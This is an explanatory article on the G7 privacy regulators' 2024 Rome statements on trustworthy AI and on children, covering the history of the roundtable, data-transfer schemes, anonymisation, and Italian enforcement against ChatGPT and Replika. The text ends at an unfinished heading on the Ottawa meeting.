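# The G7 privacy regulators' 2024 Rome statements on trustworthy AI and on children

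## The G7 privacy regulators and their Rome meeting, 2021 to October 2024

The Roundtable of G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities is a yearly meeting of the regulators who enforce privacy law in the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Two European Union bodies also belong to it. In October 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, hosted the group in Rome, where members adopted two statements on artificial intelligence, one on the regulators' own role in governing AI and one on AI and children. The statements are not binding, but several of the regulators could, in their own jurisdictions, fine companies and order them to stop using a system. At the time, governments were deciding which bodies would supervise AI.

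### What a data protection authority does

A data protection authority (DPA) is a public body that enforces privacy or data protection law. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a fair example. It monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, advises on new laws, carries out inspections and works with similar authorities elsewhere, according to its press release *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024). All members of the roundtable can investigate, and some can issue penalties and orders, according to *Promoting Enforcement Cooperation* (2024), one of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' papers from Rome.

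Personal data means, roughly, any information about a person whom someone could identify from it. The EU's main law on it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AI can involve personal data both when a system is trained and when it is used. A developer that gathers web pages or photographs to train a model also gathers the names, faces and opinions in them, and needs a legal ground under the GDPR to do so, as an advertiser would. An employer who uses an AI system to scan workers' faces handles personal data with every scan.

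Regulators had acted at both points well before Rome, without waiting for a law on AI. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities recount several cases. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had scraped people's information without their consent. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stopped Serco Leisure from using facial recognition to monitor staff attendance. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum and Rite Aid delete algorithms, and banned Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

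The G7 texts call every member a "DPA", though the term does not quite fit all of them. The FTC is a consumer protection and competition agency. Germany's member, the federal commissioner (BfDI), is one of several authorities in a federal system and deals mainly with the public sector.

### From data flows to generative AI

The BfDI's *G7-Roundtable* traces the roundtable to a 2019 speech by the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, who wanted countries to discuss the trustful exchange of data. This led to the slogan "Data Free Flow with Trust", meaning that personal data should cross borders freely as long as people can rely on its protection when it arrives. G7 digital ministers drew up a roadmap for the idea in 2021, and the privacy regulators started meeting as part of it.

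Nine bodies take part: the Garante, the ICO, the FTC, the BfDI, the EDPS, Canada's privacy commissioner, France's CNIL, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *History and membership* also lists a second American body, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, as attending; the German list and CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026) show only the FTC for the United States. The chair rotates each year with the G7 presidency. The roundtable has no legal power of its own. It cannot investigate or fine, and what it adopts takes effect only as far as each authority acts on it under its own law.

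The ICO chaired the first meeting from London, by video, on 7 and 8 September 2021. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Economic Forum joined as guests, according to the ICO's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities’ meeting*. The second meeting, in Bonn in September 2022, dealt with new regulation and technology, cross-border data flows and "data spaces" for voluntary sharing between organisations. Japan's regulator proposed work there on data flows, emerging technologies and enforcement cooperation, and the G7 regulators set up a working group for each. The ICO and CNIL lead the group on data flows, Canada leads the one on emerging technologies, and the FTC and Japan lead the one on enforcement cooperation.

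Much of the third meeting, held in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023, was about AI. ChatGPT had been released seven months earlier. In a separate Statement on Generative AI, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2023) said that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses". An FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, made the same point at a symposium in Japan, saying that "AI is not a law-free zone", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* reports. Inside Privacy's *UK and G7 Privacy Authorities Warn of Privacy Risks* (2023) lists the regulators' concerns, including the legal authority for processing personal information, transparency, explainability and security. The regulators also asked companies to practise privacy by design, building privacy protection into a product from the start.

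The regulators were already acting on this claim of jurisdiction. Italy and Canada had opened investigations into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Japan's regulator had issued notices on the use of generative AI services. The claim that the law applies left open the harder question of how it applies, for instance which legal ground, if any, lets a developer scrape the web for training data.

In the *G7 DPAs’ Communiqué* (2023) from the Tokyo meeting, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities also promised a case study on synthetic data and a paper on the vocabulary of anonymisation. They had delivered both by the time they met in Rome.

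### Three days in Rome

The Garante opened the event with a public programme on 9 October 2024, and the regulators held the roundtable on 10 and 11 October. The theme was "Privacy in the age of data". Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, told the opening session that data protection is increasingly a precondition of every other right or freedom, according to ANSA's *Stanzione, protezione dei dati pre-condizione di ogni diritto* (2024). In a statement to the conference, technology associations from the G7 countries asked for a harmonised regulatory framework, according to Anitec-Assinform's *TECH7* (2024).

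Five outside bodies contributed to a session on trustworthy AI: the Council of Europe, the OECD, the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities, the Global Privacy Enforcement Network and the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators.

The Garante's *G7 dei Garanti Privacy* (2024) lists seven final documents: a communiqué, an action plan, the two statements on AI, a comparison of two certification schemes, a paper on anonymisation terms, and the survey of enforcement cases already mentioned. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs’ Communiqué* (2024) devotes its opening pages to AI. In them, the members call data protection "more critical than ever" because so many AI technologies process personal data, and describe themselves as "key figures in the AI governance landscape". The rest follows the three lines of work from Bonn.

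### Moving data between countries

The BfDI and CNIL led the main work here, a comparison of two ways to certify a company that receives personal data from abroad. The comparison matters to the G7 because its members belong to different systems. France, Germany and Italy are subject to the GDPR, and the UK has its own version of it. Canada, Japan and the United States belong to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) System.

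The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024) explains how GDPR certification and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) System work. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data out of the European Economic Area only if the people concerned keep an equivalent level of protection. Certifying the foreign recipient is one way to ensure this. The recipient must also make binding commitments, usually by contract, which those people can enforce in European courts. The CBPR System is voluntary, and its nine members agree on common requirements. Approved private certifiers check companies against these requirements, and each member enforces the result under its domestic law. An older version, begun in 2011 among Asia-Pacific economies, had certified just over 70 companies.

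The two schemes share principles such as purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose it was collected for), security and transparency. They part on what happens when something goes wrong:

| | GDPR certification | Global CBPR System, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and redress | People can complain to a European DPA and go to a European court | Remedies depend on each member's law; certifiers must offer dispute resolution |
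| Public oversight | The recipient must accept audits by a European DPA and comply with its decisions | Each member must have an authority able to enforce the requirements |
| Government demands for data | The recipient must inform the sender, review the demand and, when necessary, challenge it | The company needs a procedure and trained staff; no rule on how to respond |
| Deletion | When the purpose of the transfer no longer requires the data | No rule on timing |
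| Data breaches | Duty to notify DPAs and individuals | No duty to notify |
| Automated decisions | Only under certain conditions, with safeguards such as human intervention | No such requirement |

Only the last row concerns AI. CBPR certification does not require a human to review the case when a company uses a model to reject an applicant from abroad.

When the authorities did the work, in the first half of 2024, the EU had not yet approved any certification scheme for transfers, and the new CBPR documents were not yet in operation. The authorities were so far comparing two sets of rules only on paper, and they said they were not aiming for mutual recognition. Privacy Daily's *Global Privacy Harmonization Challenging Italian Data Protection Official Says* (2025) reports that Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the Garante's vice-president, later attributed the gap to different traditions, one rooted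 in fundamental rights and the other in voluntary compliance and flexibility.

The gap between the CBPR and the GDPR has since narrowed somewhat. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, reports that revised CBPR requirements now address breach notification and children's data, and that more than 70% of them align with GDPR provisions. But that percentage is little evidence of alignment on redress and independent oversight, where the 2024 comparison found the deepest differences.

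### Synthetic data and the meaning of "anonymous"

The second working group had kept its two promises from Tokyo. The ICO's *G7 DPAs' Emerging Technologies Working Group use case study* describes an imaginary national health authority that holds prescription records on about 60 million people and wants an outside company to build a planning system without seeing those records. The authority therefore generates synthetic data, artificial records that copy the statistical patterns of the real ones.

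The authority first strips out direct identifiers, pools the regional records and sets aside 30% of them for validation. It trains a generative model on the rest, adding random noise so that no single patient's record has much influence on the output, a technique called differential privacy. It stops the training early if the model starts to memorise the records. It then tests usefulness by running the same queries on the real and synthetic data, such as how many people of a given age with a given condition take a given medicine, and measuring the error. Finally, its own staff and a security firm attack the result, trying among other things to work out whether a particular person was in the original data.

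This is a good checklist but much weaker evidence that synthetic data protects people, because the regulators stipulate that the authority strikes the right balance between privacy and usefulness. That balance depends on the "privacy budget", the setting that decides how much noise is added, and they give no figure for it.

The other paper concerns words with large legal consequences. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Reducing identifiability in cross-national perspective* (2024) compares three terms:

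- Anonymised data can no longer identify anyone, directly or indirectly. Across the G7 it counts as non-personal and falls outside the main requirements of data protection law.
- Pseudonymised data can identify someone only in combination with other information, such as a key that matches codes to names. It remains personal data under the EU, UK, Japanese and Californian definitions.
- De-identified data has no common meaning. Under the US health privacy rule it is no longer personal health information. Under Quebec's laws and a Canadian federal bill it still was personal information, because those texts required only that nobody could be identified directly.

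A company that removes the names from a set of records before training a model on them may therefore fall outside privacy law in one country and still be fully subject to it in another. Several regulators accept that some risk of re-identification will remain even in anonymous data, and the ICO takes the view that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

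### Enforcement, and a plan for the year

Cooperation on enforcement is difficult because one regulator often cannot easily get information from another. In Tokyo the group had adopted a standard request form. In Rome the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities encouraged members to write the form into their bilateral agreements, and reported three new ones, all involving the ICO: with Japan's regulator (October 2023), the EDPS (November 2023) and the BfDI (June 2024). This fits the ICO's position, because since Brexit it has been outside the EDPB, where EU authorities coordinate their cases.

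The survey of enforcement cases was meant to identify common priorities for joint work. On AI, it mostly shows authorities acting separately in their own jurisdictions. The exception is the EDPB's ChatGPT task force, whose members share information about their cases, but it is an EU arrangement, not a G7 one.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs' Action Plan* (2024) has 33 points for 2024/25, ten of which are promises to continue existing work. The members undertook to exchange expertise on AI, keep studying its use by children, and follow new AI laws, including the role of DPAs under them. They also agreed to "identify opportunities" for joint or coordinated enforcement action. No task has its own deadline, and the members agreed only to evaluate progress during 2025, including at the next roundtable in Canada.

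### The American footnote

A first-page footnote in both the communiqué and the action plan says that the FTC attended through "one of its five Commissioners". Neither document names the commissioner, nor do the press releases from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (*Privacy Commissioner meets with G7 counterparts to advance global leadership*, 2024), the BfDI (2024) and the EDPS. No public source establishes who it was. The Tokyo communiqué has no such footnote.

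The wording matters because the FTC takes its formal decisions by a vote of its commissioners, and one commissioner alone cannot commit the agency. Commissioners are careful about this in public. Holyoak (2025), for example, opened an unrelated speech, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy*, by saying that its views were not necessarily those of the FTC or any other commissioner. A G7 summit of competition authorities a week before Rome offers a suggestive contrast. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, joined in issuing the summit's communiqué, and the agency announced it in a press release, *Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Participate in Summit* (2024).

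However, Cerrina Feroni told ANSA that all seven countries had agreed unanimously to all seven documents, and the FTC co-chaired the working group behind one of them. The American representative probably agreed to the texts, and the footnote was there to keep that agreement from being read as a decision of the full commission. It is unknown whether the commission ever endorsed the Rome documents, so it is safest to describe the United States as a participant without claiming that the FTC formally endorsed them.

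## The October 2024 statement on data protection authorities and trustworthy AI

The regulators made their case for a role in governing AI in 18 numbered paragraphs, published as the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024). The first five are background. They recall that the G7's digital ministers, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had already called for AI that respects privacy. The argument itself starts in paragraph 6 and has four premises:

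1. Many AI technologies, including generative AI, depend on personal data.
2. Privacy law already applies to them, as the regulators had said in Tokyo in 2023.
3. DPAs have significant experience with AI.
4. DPAs are fully independent, so their decisions are impartial.

The regulators conclude that governments must include DPAs in AI governance "by design" and should give them enough staff and money to do the work.

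The phrase echoes privacy by design. The regulators argue that governments should build DPAs into the institutions that govern AI, just as companies should build data protection into their products. The analogy is neat but gives their proposal little support. Companies can make products that respect privacy without a regulator's involvement. DPAs can also enforce privacy law against AI developers without a seat on any AI body, as several had done before the Rome statements.

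If privacy law already applies to AI, DPAs already have authority over the personal data in AI systems. That is a good reason to let them keep this authority when a new AI law is passed, and to consult them on that law. It is a much weaker reason to make a DPA the main supervisor of AI, responsible for whether a surgical robot is safe as well as whether its maker handled patients' records lawfully. The word "included" could refer to any of these three roles.

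The regulators do not ask for any particular power, name an institution that should admit them, set a deadline or say how much money they want. They mention the EU AI Act, under which European governments were about to choose their AI supervisors, only once, in a list of three legal instruments that put privacy principles into practice. The statement is probably vague because nine authorities working under such different laws had to agree on it.

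Besides the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, that list includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and little more than three months after the Rome meeting. The order had offered weak support even before then. Greco points out in *Balancing Privacy and Innovation in AI Adoption across the G7* that it imposed no federal privacy rules on AI. It called on Congress to pass a privacy law, which Congress had not done, and told federal agencies to write guidelines for evaluating privacy-preserving techniques.

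### The five closing claims

Paragraph 18 contains five claims that the regulators want others to recognise.

The first is that DPAs are "human-centric by default", because they already exist to protect people's rights. The claim has some merit, since a DPA starts from the person whose data is being used, while a product safety inspector starts from the product and a competition authority from the market. The description fits the European members best and the FTC less well, because the FTC mostly enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

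The authorities also claim that many data protection principles, including fairness, accountability, transparency and security, can carry over to AI governance. But the meaning of these terms changes when they are applied to AI. Transparency in privacy law largely means telling people what happens to their data, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic system also needs to know how often it is wrong and for which patients. Similarly, a data protection authority is used to asking whether a company keeps personal data secure, but the security of an AI system also depends on whether an attacker could take control of it.

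The third claim is that DPAs supervise "a core component of AI", namely personal data. This repeats the first premise in a stronger form.

The fourth is that DPAs can deal with problems at their source. They can examine how a developer builds a system ("upstream") as well as how organisations use it ("downstream"), so they can act before a technology spreads. For instance, if a DPA finds that a developer had no right to its training data, it could in principle step in before other companies build products on the resulting model.

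Finally, the regulators claim experience from their work on facial recognition, tax evasion, education, employees' data and manipulative AI tools aimed at children. They also cite a long list of resolutions, working papers and guidelines from international associations of DPAs. These documents show that the regulators have been thinking about AI for years, but are weaker evidence that the regulators can make a company change its behaviour.

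### AI risks without personal data

The regulators begin with a claim about "many AI technologies" but end by placing personal data at the core of AI development in general, which goes too far. Personal data clearly matters to chatbots, facial recognition and hiring software. But an AI system can run a chemical plant using only readings from pumps and valves, and a fault in it could kill people without involving anyone's personal data.

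Cyberattacks are less clear-cut. The developer of a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software probably trained it on text containing people's names, so a DPA may well have jurisdiction over the training. But the danger comes from what the model can do, and removing every name from the training data would hardly make it worse at breaking in. The DPA's expertise becomes relevant again if the attackers steal customers' records.

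In paragraph 6, the regulators write that AI can lead to bias against people even when it does not directly process their data, and they also mention deepfakes and disinformation. Suppose a city plans its bus routes with a model built on neighbourhood averages, and the poorest districts lose out. Data protection law may not cover this harm at all, so it is a better argument for a regulator with a broader mandate than for a data protection authority.

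Seven months before the Rome statement, three Italian civil society groups had proposed that Italy create a new, independent AI authority instead of giving the job to an existing body. Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes made the proposal in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024). They call data protection fundamental, but argue that AI also raises questions of ethics, safety, economics and innovation, which require staff from many disciplines. They also argue that an existing authority would bring its own agenda and might already be overloaded, and that splitting the work among several authorities, each confined to its traditional field, would make it hard to respond quickly or consistently. Under their proposal, the new body would work closely with the Garante and draw on its experience.

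The regulators' best reply is in paragraph 16, where they accept that AI calls for cooperation with authorities for competition, electronic communications, consumer protection and other fields, so no single body needs to know everything. A new authority would also spend its first years hiring and learning the work, and would still have to deal with the Garante whenever a case involved personal data. But this only partly answers the three groups' complaint about fragmentation. The regulators want DPAs "at the forefront" of the cooperation and do not explain who decides when, for example, a DPA and a product safety authority disagree about the same system.

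Tech7 (2024), the group of technology associations that addressed the Rome conference, wanted regulators to interpret privacy law flexibly, according to risk and in the same way across countries. It took no position on who should supervise AI, but it worried about how privacy rules would interact with new AI rules. It also asked DPAs to weigh the effects of their interpretations on innovation, economic growth and the benefits to society. That request is in tension with paragraph 12, where the regulators describe their decisions as focused on protecting fundamental rights.

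Tech7 has a point about conflicting interpretations, which the regulators' own paper on the word "anonymous" had documented. Its main example, health data, is less convincing. Tech7 warns that regulation should not discourage the use of this data and cites a figure that 97% of it goes unused, but it attributes this to the data being unstructured, which looser privacy rules would not fix.

### Experience and early action: the ChatGPT case

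The Garante's case against OpenAI is a good test of the claims about experience and early action, since it was among the first actions by any regulator against a generative AI service. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, sets out what followed:

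| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | It suspends the ban and orders OpenAI to take several measures |
| 26 January 2024 | It opens proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's DPA formally recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month public information campaign |
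| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |

After the temporary ban, OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age verification system and argues that OpenAI would not have made any of these changes voluntarily. That is impossible to prove, but the changes came within weeks of the ban, and the Garante had set conditions for OpenAI's return to Italy.

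The Garante announced its decision to fine OpenAI only after the Rome meeting. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, had begun training its models without first identifying a legal ground, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign ordered in 2023. The court annulled the decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it, and did not examine any of these findings.

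The reason is the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that country's DPA normally takes the lead on processing that affects people across borders. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national DPA could act. Once Ireland recognised the subsidiary, the Garante sent the infringements it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished. The Tribunale di Roma rejected this division. Following a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, it held that any case without a final decision must move to the new lead authority. It added that how long an infringement lasted is a question about the merits, which a court should not have to decide just to determine which authority is competent.

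Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find this unpersuasive because they think the court never showed how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at launch. By the same reasoning, they argue, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that a dozen European authorities are investigating, could defeat all the pending cases by setting up a subsidiary a month before the first fine. The court assumed that cases would continue in the new lead country, so this gap is a risk but not yet established. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

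No court has therefore upheld or rejected the Garante's findings. The Garante removed the decision from its website "temporarily" after the judgment, according to the notice at Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. The ruling is a greater threat to fines than to emergency action, since the judge noted that the GDPR still lets a national DPA take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection.

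The Garante's ChatGPT case is mixed evidence for the claim that DPAs have experience. The Garante knew which questions to ask and got results, but its fine was overturned on data protection grounds. Other authorities had sent their ChatGPT cases to Ireland. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations in 2023, but no European DPA other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period as of March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

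The case is poor evidence that DPAs catch problems at their source. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the ban, and the Garante reacted to a bug that was already in the news. In a similar case in July 2026, the Garante fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had assessed the risks to people's data late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

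Ireland's DPA offers a better example, although it has no seat of its own at the G7 roundtable. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause a plan to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it gave people clearer notices and better ways to object, and added technical safeguards such as removing identifying details. In August 2024 the DPA went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. So a DPA can act upstream, at least when it learns of a developer's plans in time.

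### Independence

The regulators write in paragraph 12 that "DPAs act in full independence" and that this guarantees impartial decisions. Events have since undermined the claim of independence in the United States and possibly the claim of impartiality in Italy.

At the time of the Rome meeting, US law allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter, who had spoken at the 2023 symposium in Japan, sued. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

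The majority regards presidential control as a form of accountability, since officials answer to the president, who answers to voters. The three dissenters objected that the ruling upsets more than a century of law and practice. Whichever side is right about the constitution, an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss over policy is not fully independent in the sense of paragraph 12. It may still enforce the law vigorously, but a commissioner who takes on an AI company favoured by the White House now risks losing the job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the members of dozens of other US commissions probably have no more protection, though the Federal Reserve is an exception.

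Late in 2025, after reports by the television programme Report, Italian opposition politicians called on the board of the Garante, which had hosted the Rome meeting, to resign. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, called the accusations totally unfounded and refused, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione*. On 15 January 2026 the finance police searched the authority's headquarters. Prosecutors were investigating Stanzione and the three other board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption behind the authority's decisions, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026). Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene". One member, Guido Scorza, resigned. The allegations remain unproven, and the outcome of the investigation is not known.

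Even so, the affair exposed a weakness in the regulators' reasoning. Independence keeps a government from dictating a regulator's decisions, but it cannot guarantee that those decisions are impartial, and it makes a board hard to remove when people doubt its impartiality. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) warns that DPAs' independence can become immunity unless strong outside accountability balances it.

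Dismissing the board early would be legally difficult. As Progetto Winston Smith's *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (2026) explains, Italy's parliament elects the four members for a single seven-year term, and the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2014 case against Hungary that cutting such a term short violates a DPA's independence. The digital rights group would rather make the Garante's work easier to check. It complains that the authority has no public policy for choosing its cases, and proposes published priorities and a public register of investigations. It also wants the Garante to open cases on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and to act against international platforms only together with other European authorities. Requiring joint action would have a drawback, since the 2023 ban on ChatGPT was quick partly because the Garante did not wait for other authorities.

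The three remaining board members were still deciding cases together in June 2026, according to PPC Land. Adnkronos' *Il Garante della privacy italiano sanziona Meta per 805 milioni di euro* (2026) reports that the Garante fined Meta €805 million in November after finding that Facebook had read pictures and videos in users' personal galleries without telling them.

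## The statement on AI and children, and the later meetings in Ottawa and Paris

The other AI text from Rome, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024), is more practical. The regulators claim a leading role in spotting risks to children, but most of the text covers those risks and what companies should do about them.

The regulators give two reasons for treating children as a separate case. First, today's children will be the first to grow up in a world strongly influenced by AI. Second, they are more vulnerable than adults because they understand less about digital privacy, are still developing and have little experience of life. The second reason is stronger. Most adults know that a talking product belongs to a company with its own interests, even if many have no idea where their data goes, but a seven-year-old may not know this. The regulators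 never say what ages they mean by "children and young people", although a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old need very different protection.

### Decisions, manipulation and training data

The regulators worry about automated decisions that families cannot challenge. Suppose a local authority uses a model to decide which pupils get extra help, and turns a child down. The parents will struggle to object if they do not know that a model made the decision or which facts counted against their child. The regulators add that this can lead to discriminatory bias. Secrecy hides bias rather than causing it, since each family sees only its own result.

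The regulators list toys and AI companions, which are chatbots built to act as a friend or partner, under manipulation. Children may bond with them and then reveal sensitive information or act against their own interests. The regulators also include deepfakes in this category, among them "nudification", which means turning an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. This is a separate problem, because the girl in the picture may never have used an AI system. A classmate can make the image with her photograph and an app, so making chatbots safe for children to use would not help her.

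The last concern is the training of models on children's data, whether developers scrape it from the web or capture it through connected devices. The regulators write only that this "can" violate children's rights. They do not explain when it would be lawful, for instance whether developers may use photographs that parents have posted publicly.

### A talking bear and the six measures

The regulators ask developers and users of AI to take six measures. An AI toy, for example, might be a bear with a microphone and no screen. It would send what a seven-year-old girl says to a server, where a language model would write a reply for the bear to speak.

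Privacy by design would mean building privacy protections into the bear before anyone sold it. The bear might listen only while the girl squeezes its paw, and the server might delete each recording as soon as it has turned the speech into text. She would not need an account in her own name.

The maker would also have to limit the risks of addiction, manipulation and discrimination. The bear should not say that it will be lonely when she goes to dinner, or offer to keep secrets from her parents. Discrimination is easy to overlook in a toy, but a bear would discriminate if it could not understand a child with a stammer.

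The regulators want to protect children from commercial exploitation, including targeting and profiling. If the girl says she loves horses, the maker should not store this to advertise a toy horse to her, and the bear should not suggest that she ask for one.

The maker would also document its constraints on training data and outputs. It would record whether, and under what conditions, it trains on children's conversations. It would list what the bear must not talk about, such as sex or how to light the stove, and keep its test results. A toy company that rents its model from an AI developer can document the constraints on outputs, but it may never have seen the training data.

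A privacy impact assessment is a written study of what could go wrong with people's data. The UK's ICO has published a sample for a connected toy, and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Joint Paper on Connected Home Devices and Children's Privacy* (2026) later referred manufacturers to it. For a talking toy bear, a good assessment would cover a visiting friend whose parents have not agreed to anything. It would also settle what the company does if a child tells the bear that someone at home is hitting her. The regulators suggest considering AI tools made specifically for children, which here would mean designing the bear's chatbot for children rather than simply using one made for adults.

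Finally, for transparency, the bear could tell the girl in a sentence that it is a machine and that a company receives what she says. Her parents would need to know more, such as what the company keeps and for how long.

These measures can conflict. The maker would like to keep the bear's conversations to show that it avoids forbidden subjects, but privacy by design is a reason to delete them. The regulators do not say which should take priority. The maker could test the bear on invented conversations before selling it, but real children will say things that no tester thought of.

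### Age and explanations

The regulators want the measures to cover technologies "likely to be accessed" by children as well as those designed for them, such as the bear. But the company behind a general chatbot, unlike the bear's maker, does not know roughly how old its users are. It could ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. It could demand an identity document or a face scan, but then it would collect more data from everyone, including adults. Or it could guess users' ages from what they write, which means monitoring them. The Rome statement does not address this problem.

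It is also unclear how far a chatbot can meet the demand for transparency. The regulators favour models that allow "traceability and explainability of how an algorithm produces specific results". A school that awards places by a points formula can meet this standard because parents can check the points. A current chatbot calculates each piece of its reply from billions of learned numbers, and researchers can only partly trace why it gave a particular answer. Asking the chatbot for its reasons does not solve this, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation.

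Taken literally, the measure would probably rule out the talking bear, but the regulators present explainable AI as a goal. The maker can still publish what data it collects and how it tested the toy. That would help parents decide whether to buy the bear, but it would not explain why the bear made a particular frightening remark.

### Replika

The Garante had acted against an AI companion well before the Rome meeting. Replika, a chatbot from the San Francisco company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked access from the country. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on several conditions, including that Luka introduce an age gate, which asks for a date of birth, and a waiting period to stop a rejected child from immediately trying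 another date.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) contains the final findings on Replika. On the day of the original order, the app asked new users for their name, email address and gender but not their age, although Luka said the service was only for adults. Replika did not block users who made clear that they were minors, and it exposed them to the risk of sexually explicit replies. Luka had also failed to identify a legal ground for each use of personal data, and its privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English.

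The authority announced in a press release of 19 May 2025 that it had fined Luka €5 million. It gave the company 30 days to correct the remaining faults. The 2025 decision orders Luka to change its privacy policy and age checks but does not reimpose the block, although IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* calls this a reaffirmed ban.

Replika's age gate was still easy to bypass in April 2025. A child could register with a false date of birth, correct it afterwards and keep using the service. Someone browsing in private mode could get around the 24-hour waiting period with a new email address, even a made-up one. During a conversation, Replika asked users to confirm their age only if they said unambiguously that they were under 18.

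The Garante held that Luka had collected too much data by not checking ages, because a service for adults does not need children's data. By this reasoning, asking users for one more fact can reduce the data a company collects overall. The argument is convincing for a date of birth but less so for a scan of every user's passport.

The Replika case is good evidence that companies may release companions without basic protection for children, and that a DPA can make them add some. It is weaker evidence of manipulation. Frederick Bingham, who wrote the IAPP piece, describes a design that seems to encourage rapid bonding through virtual gifts, talk of love and frequent affectionate messages. In January 2025 three American groups complained to the FTC that Luka had deliberately fostered emotional dependence. The Garante's findings, however, concerned privacy notices, age checks and the legal grounds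 for processing data. It referred to press reports and to cases of self-harm abroad, but did not establish that Replika had manipulated any particular child.

Luka also told the Garante that it used users' reactions and snippets of their conversations to improve its model, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. Since Luka had not checked ages, some of this data may well have come from children. The Garante left the lawfulness of this training to a separate inquiry, whose outcome is not known.

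Luka has appealed the decision, and no ruling is known. The appeal could raise the same issue that led to the OpenAI fine being overturned. Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which might have made the Dutch authority responsible, but the Garante found that Luka had not shown this.

The Garante's later case against Character.AI involved a service that does admit minors. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the authority again found problems with age checks and safeguards for children. The company broke the GDPR's duty to carry out an impact assessment, among other provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000*. At least one of the Rome measures, the impact assessment, is therefore already a legal duty in the EU when the processing is likely to be risky.

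### Ottawa, June 2025

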